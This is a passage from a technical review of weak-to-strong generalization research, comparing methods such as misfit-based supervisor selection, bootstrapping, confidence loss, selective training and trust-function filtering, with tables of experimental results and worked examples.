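$$C = \sigma\big(\ell(\text{preferred}) - \ell(\text{rejected})\big)$$

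where $\ell$ is the average log probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 means that the model favours the wrong reply. Their main measure, which they call blind-spot deception, is the fraction of the student's errors on which the student's score is below 0.25 while the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The name suggests intent, but the measure only detects confident mistakes.

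The experiments used supervisors and students from the Llama family, trained by different methods and tested on two datasets of human preferences about safe or harmless replies. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on the preferred replies. The reinforcement learning methods first train a reward model, using human preferences when training the supervisor and the supervisor's preferences when training the student.

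| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Supervised | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Supervised | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Students trained by reinforcement learning made confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots more often than students trained by supervised fine-tuning. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor trained by reinforcement learning led to far more of these errors than the supervised one, but the reverse was true on HH-RLHF. Changing the supervisor can therefore change the student's errors considerably, but the results do not show what happens at middling strength, because Osooli and colleagues varied how the supervisors were trained and did not rank them by strength.

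Osooli and colleagues found that the measure was highest when the student's confidence scores varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight combinations of training and dataset. They describe the correlations as exploratory because there were only eight combinations. The relationship follows partly from how the measure is defined. The scores of students that had supervised fine-tuning had a standard deviation of only about 0.12 to 0.16, so few could fall below 0.25. In the most extreme case, shown in the bottom row of the table, the standard deviation was about 0.30, which leaves much more room for confident mistakes.

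The measure also doesn't show whether the student copied these mistakes. The supervisor's labels record only which reply is better, so a supervisor with a score of 0.48 produces the same wrong label as one with a score of 0.05. A student that is confidently wrong may have learned a rule behind many slight leanings in the supervisor's answers, or it may have made the mistake by itself. Comparing the student with a ceiling model on the same questions would separate these explanations, but Osooli and colleagues present their measure's not needing a ceiling model as an advantage.

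## Choosing and correcting supervisors

A developer with several supervisors available would normally use the most accurate one. If copied errors can increase as supervisors improve, the most accurate supervisor could produce a worse student than a weaker one would. The developer can then look for a better way to choose, or keep the most accurate supervisor and try to stop the student from copying its mistakes.

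### Subtracting the misfit

Charikar and colleagues use the misfit theorem, which caps the student's error at the supervisor's error minus the misfit, to choose among supervisors. Their rule is to train one student on each supervisor's labels, subtract each student's misfit from its supervisor's error, and keep the student with the smallest result. If the student's class is flat and contains the target, this result equals the student's actual error, $\varphi E$.

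Measuring the supervisor's error requires true labels, although measuring misfit does not. Anyone with true labels can score the students on them directly, without assuming anything about the function class. The rule is therefore mainly useful to someone who knows from earlier tests how accurate the supervisors are but has no labels left to test the students.

On Lipop and ESOL, two of the three molecular datasets, the rule picked the supervisor whose student had the lowest error. On ESOL, however, it ranked the supervisor with a hidden size of 24 last of eight, although its student was fourth best. On FreeSolv it picked a supervisor whose student had an error of 5.0, against 3.8 for the best. Choosing the largest supervisor would have led to the same picks on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with a student error of 4.8. These datasets therefore don't test the rule in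 the case where it is needed, when a better supervisor produces a worse student.

The rule can also go wrong if part of the target lies outside the student's class. For a linear student, Li and Cai's formulas imply that

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} = \text{student's error} - 2A - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{out}}\,e_{\text{out}}]$$

where $A$ is the floor and $f_{\text{out}}$ is the part of the target that the student cannot express. The $2A$ is the same for every supervisor, so it doesn't affect the ranking, although it can make the result negative, as happened on ESOL and FreeSolv. The last term differs between supervisors. Suppose the floor is 1. The first supervisor has a representable error of 1 and answers zero on the part that the student cannot express. The second has a representable error of 2, plus an error of 1 outside the class that is unrelated to the truth. Their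 errors are 2 and 3 and the misfits are 0 and 2, so the rule gives 2 and 1 and picks the second supervisor. The students' errors are 2 and 3, so the first was the right choice.

### Two worlds that look the same

Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot replace the true labels, however much of it there is. In their example, each input has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors are

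$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

so a student trained on the first learns $2u+z$ and one trained on the second learns $-2u+z$. In one world the truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$, and in the other it is $-(\tfrac12 u + v)$. The inputs, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are identical in both.

| | Supervisor 1's error | Its student's error | Gain | Supervisor 2's error | Its student's error | Gain |
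|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| Second world | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

In the first world, for example, supervisor 1's error is $1.5u + z$, with a mean squared size of $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$. Its student loses $v$, which the supervisor had right, and this adds 1 to the error. Without true labels, no procedure can determine whether training on supervisor 1 will raise the error by 1 or lower it by 3, and any guess will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The gain is also a poor guide to which student is better, since in both worlds the supervisor with a gain of 3 produces the student with the larger error.

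Mixing the supervisors is safer. A student trained on the average of the two sets of labels learns $z$ alone and has an error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 4.25. The best mix gives weight 5/8 to the more accurate supervisor and lowers the error to 2, but no method without true labels can guarantee an expected error below 2.25.

The example shows that someone who suspects a danger zone cannot confirm it by training more students and comparing their answers. The example is not itself a danger zone, because the more accurate supervisor produces the better student in each world.

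### How many clean labels it takes

Expanding the squares shows what is missing. The difference between two students' errors is

$$d(s_1,f) - d(s_2,f) = \mathbb{E}[s_1^2 - s_2^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_1 - s_2)]$$

Unlabelled data gives the first term. The second is a single number, the average product of the truth and the difference between the students, and a sample of clean labels can estimate it. In the two worlds, $s_1 - s_2$ is $4u$ and that average is 2 or −2. Each clean label gives one value, which in the first world is 6 or −2, so 16 labels give an average with a standard error of 1. A chooser who judged by its sign would pick the wrong student about one time in forty. (If these were known to be the only two possible truths, one label would be enough.)

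The number of labels needed depends mostly on how close the students are in accuracy. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Suppose two students disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions and one is 2 points more accurate. With about 1,000 random clean labels, the difference is twice its standard error. A half-point difference would need about 16,000 labels to reach the same ratio.

Li and Cai show that using $n$ clean labels to choose a mix of several supervisors adds an error of about $\sigma^2 d/n$. The term $\sigma^2$ covers the noise in the labels and any part of the truth the estimate leaves unexplained, and $d$ is the number of comparisons that unlabelled data leaves unresolved. $d$ is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however many features the student has. With five supervisors, a $\sigma^2$ of 1 and 100 labels, the added error is at most about 0.04. Knowing exactly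 how the supervisors were trained can reduce $d$, but developers rarely know this for language models.

Random labels can miss the errors that matter. If a supervisor's shortcut fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random labels contain none of the failures 37% of the time. Li and Cai treat this problem in general but assume that the clean labels are a random sample. Inputs on which the two students agree contribute nothing to the second term of their formula, which suggests labeling only the inputs on which the students disagree. In the example with a 2-point difference, about 100 such labels are as useful as 1,000 random ones. The shortcut's failures will be among these inputs if only one student learned it, but this method cannot reveal them if both did.

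All of this assumes squared error and students that learn linearly, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data. Their main practical lesson is that a modest number of clean labels is more useful for this decision than any amount of unlabelled data. That probably carries over to other kinds of models, since finished students of any kind can be scored on clean labels.

### Crossing the gap in steps

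Another option is to avoid a large gap between supervisor and student. In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues deliberately used mid-strength supervisors in their chains, putting two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student.

On chess, the accuracy of students trained directly by the weak supervisor levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student grew, while bootstrapped students kept improving with size. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. This makes sense, because chess was the only one of the three where PGR fell as students got larger.

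In the earlier model, if the students in a chain of three copy shares $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ of their supervisors' errors, the final error is $\varphi_1\varphi_2\varphi_3 E$. Three steps with a copied share of 0.7 leave 34% of the original error, compared with 60% for a single jump with a share of 0.6. Three steps with a share of 0.95 leave 86%. If students copy nearly everything from near peers, as the growth account predicts, chaining should help little.

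For three reasons, the chess result is fairly weak evidence against mid-strength supervisors being so harmful that a chain through them backfires. The intermediate models had learned from weak labels, so their errors differed from those of an ordinary mid-strength supervisor trained on true labels. The single jump was easy to beat, since its PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors. Each step also used 50,000 new puzzles, so the chains had three times as much weakly labelled data.

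### The confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss keeps the supervisor and changes how the student learns from it. If $g$ is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes" and $s$ is the student's, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(g, s) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat s, s)$$

where $\hat s$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. Each training step works as follows.

1. The student gives a probability to every example in a batch.
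2. The method sets a threshold so that exactly half the batch lies above it, because half the true answers in these balanced datasets are "yes".
3. It rounds the student's probabilities at that threshold to get $\hat s$.
4. It trains the student towards the mixture $(1-\alpha)g + \alpha\hat s$.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student leans towards "no". At $\alpha = 0.75$, the target probability of "yes" is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, so the student learns "no" despite the label. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the target always falls on the student's side.

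The method therefore resembles early stopping. The supervisor briefly shows the student what the task is, and then the student mostly reinforces its own answers. This should keep out errors that the student learns late, including noise and elaborate rules. It should do little about a crude shortcut that the student learns immediately, and might even entrench it.

The results fit that interpretation. At the largest gap, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Real supervisors' errors are not random, so the loss must have removed some systematic ones. But most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt included the supervisor's answer.

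Burns and colleagues tested the loss across the whole range of supervisor and student sizes, and no one has tested the other corrections as broadly. The loss sometimes hurt performance when the gap between supervisor and student was small. It also did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it hurt performance on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

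A simpler method is to train only on the labels that the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% of examples in each class. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. A likely explanation is that better labels gain less from filtering, while the filter still discards at least 80% of the data. The pattern would also fit the hypothesis if middling supervisors were often confidently wrong, but this is less likely because the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so the supervisor's confidence matched its accuracy.

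### Using the student's own answers

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, discard the supervisor's label whenever the student's own answer seems likely to be right. They have the student answer questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions with true labels, and train it to predict which of its answers are right. On a new task, they use the student's answer as the label if its predicted probability of being right is above 80%. Otherwise they keep the supervisor's label, smoothed by giving 10% of the weight to a weighted average of the labels on similar questions.

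They tested this with two supervisors, the smallest GPT-2 model and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| SciQ | Qwen 1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
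| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| BoolQ | Qwen 1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen 1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The stronger supervisor produced the better student with every method on every dataset. Estimated excess copying under plain fine-tuning, calculated from PGR as before, was also lower with the stronger supervisor, falling from about 44 to 33 points on SciQ, 68 to 43 on BoolQ and 54 to 40 on CosmosQA. This is some evidence against a peak in copying between these two strengths, but a comparison of only two supervisors could miss a peak between or beyond them.

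Selective training can remove systematic errors, because it replaces the supervisor's answer with the student's regardless of what caused the mistake. It works only on questions the student can already answer. On other questions, smoothing averages out scattered mistakes but does not remove a mistake the supervisor makes on all similar questions.

Some of the improvement also comes from the extra true labels. Lang, Huang and Li found that training the student on ARC's true labels alongside the Qwen supervisor's labels, without selecting anything, produced 1.9 of the 2.5 points gained on SciQ, 1.7 of 2.5 on BoolQ and 0.9 of 2.5 on CosmosQA. The classifier trained on ARC to recognise the student's correct answers also transferred poorly to hard tasks, where developers would most need it. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifier scored 89% on SciQ but 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of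 commonsense reasoning, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters the supervisor's labels with a small network. After the supervisor answers a question, the network uses the supervisor's last hidden layer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The network is trained on questions with true labels, usually from a different dataset. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimated probabilities.

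One set of experiments used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters as the supervisor. Its accuracy averaged 52.6% over five multiple-choice benchmarks. On the same benchmarks, a student with 14 billion parameters averaged 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% with filtered weak labels and 87.0% with the same number of true labels. On chess puzzles, the supervisor found the right move only 6.9% of the time, and the student reached 38.1%, 44.1% and 39.9% respectively.

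The chess student did better than one trained on true labels partly because the filter chose different puzzles. About 95% of the labels it kept matched the dataset's answers. Correcting the other 5% lowered accuracy slightly, to 43.6%, so the advantage came mainly from which puzzles the student saw. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone does not explain the advantage. Random weak labels on puzzles of matching difficulty helped smaller students but not larger ones.

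A filter that turns such a poor supervisor's output into labels that are 95% correct must remove systematic errors as well as noise. But it can detect only the kinds of failure that occur in its training data. A shortcut that happens to work on the labelled questions will be scored as trustworthy on new ones, and the few errors that remain may well come from such shortcuts. The trust scores also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied them to a different type of task.

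One study used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train the same eight-billion-parameter student under three supervisors of different strengths, then tested it on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The strongest supervisor was the student itself before this training.

| Supervisor's test accuracy | Student, random weak labels | Student, filtered labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
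| 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| 10.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

The middling supervisor produced the best student, but the students trained on true labels follow the same pattern, so the supervisor's errors probably aren't the cause. The shortfall relative to students trained on true labels barely changes, at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 points without the filter and 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 with it. There is no sign that strong students imitate a mid-strength supervisor's errors most readily, though such an effect would be hard to detect with shortfalls this small.

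Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated bootstrapping on chess, with each student supervising the next larger one. Without the filter, the 14-billion-parameter student at the end of the chain scored 39.1%, only a point more than after a single jump. With the filter, it scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% after a single jump from the smallest supervisor and 46.1% after one from an eight-billion-parameter supervisor. The intermediate supervisors clearly helped here, although the filter had removed most of the errors the hypothesis is about.

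The paper also describes how to set the filter's cutoff with a small set of clean labels from the new task. Among the $n$ clean examples that score above the cutoff, the observed error rate $\hat r$ gives an upper limit of

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on the true error rate, which fails with probability at most $\delta$ for a cutoff fixed in advance. The developer picks the lowest cutoff that keeps the limit under a target. In the paper's example, with a target of 10%, the filter kept 16% of the weak labels. At a $\delta$ of 5%, meeting that target takes about 150 clean examples above the cutoff even if none of them is wrong, which means more than 900 in all when the filter keeps 16%. The limit also covers only the number of errors, not whether they follow a rule that the student can learn.
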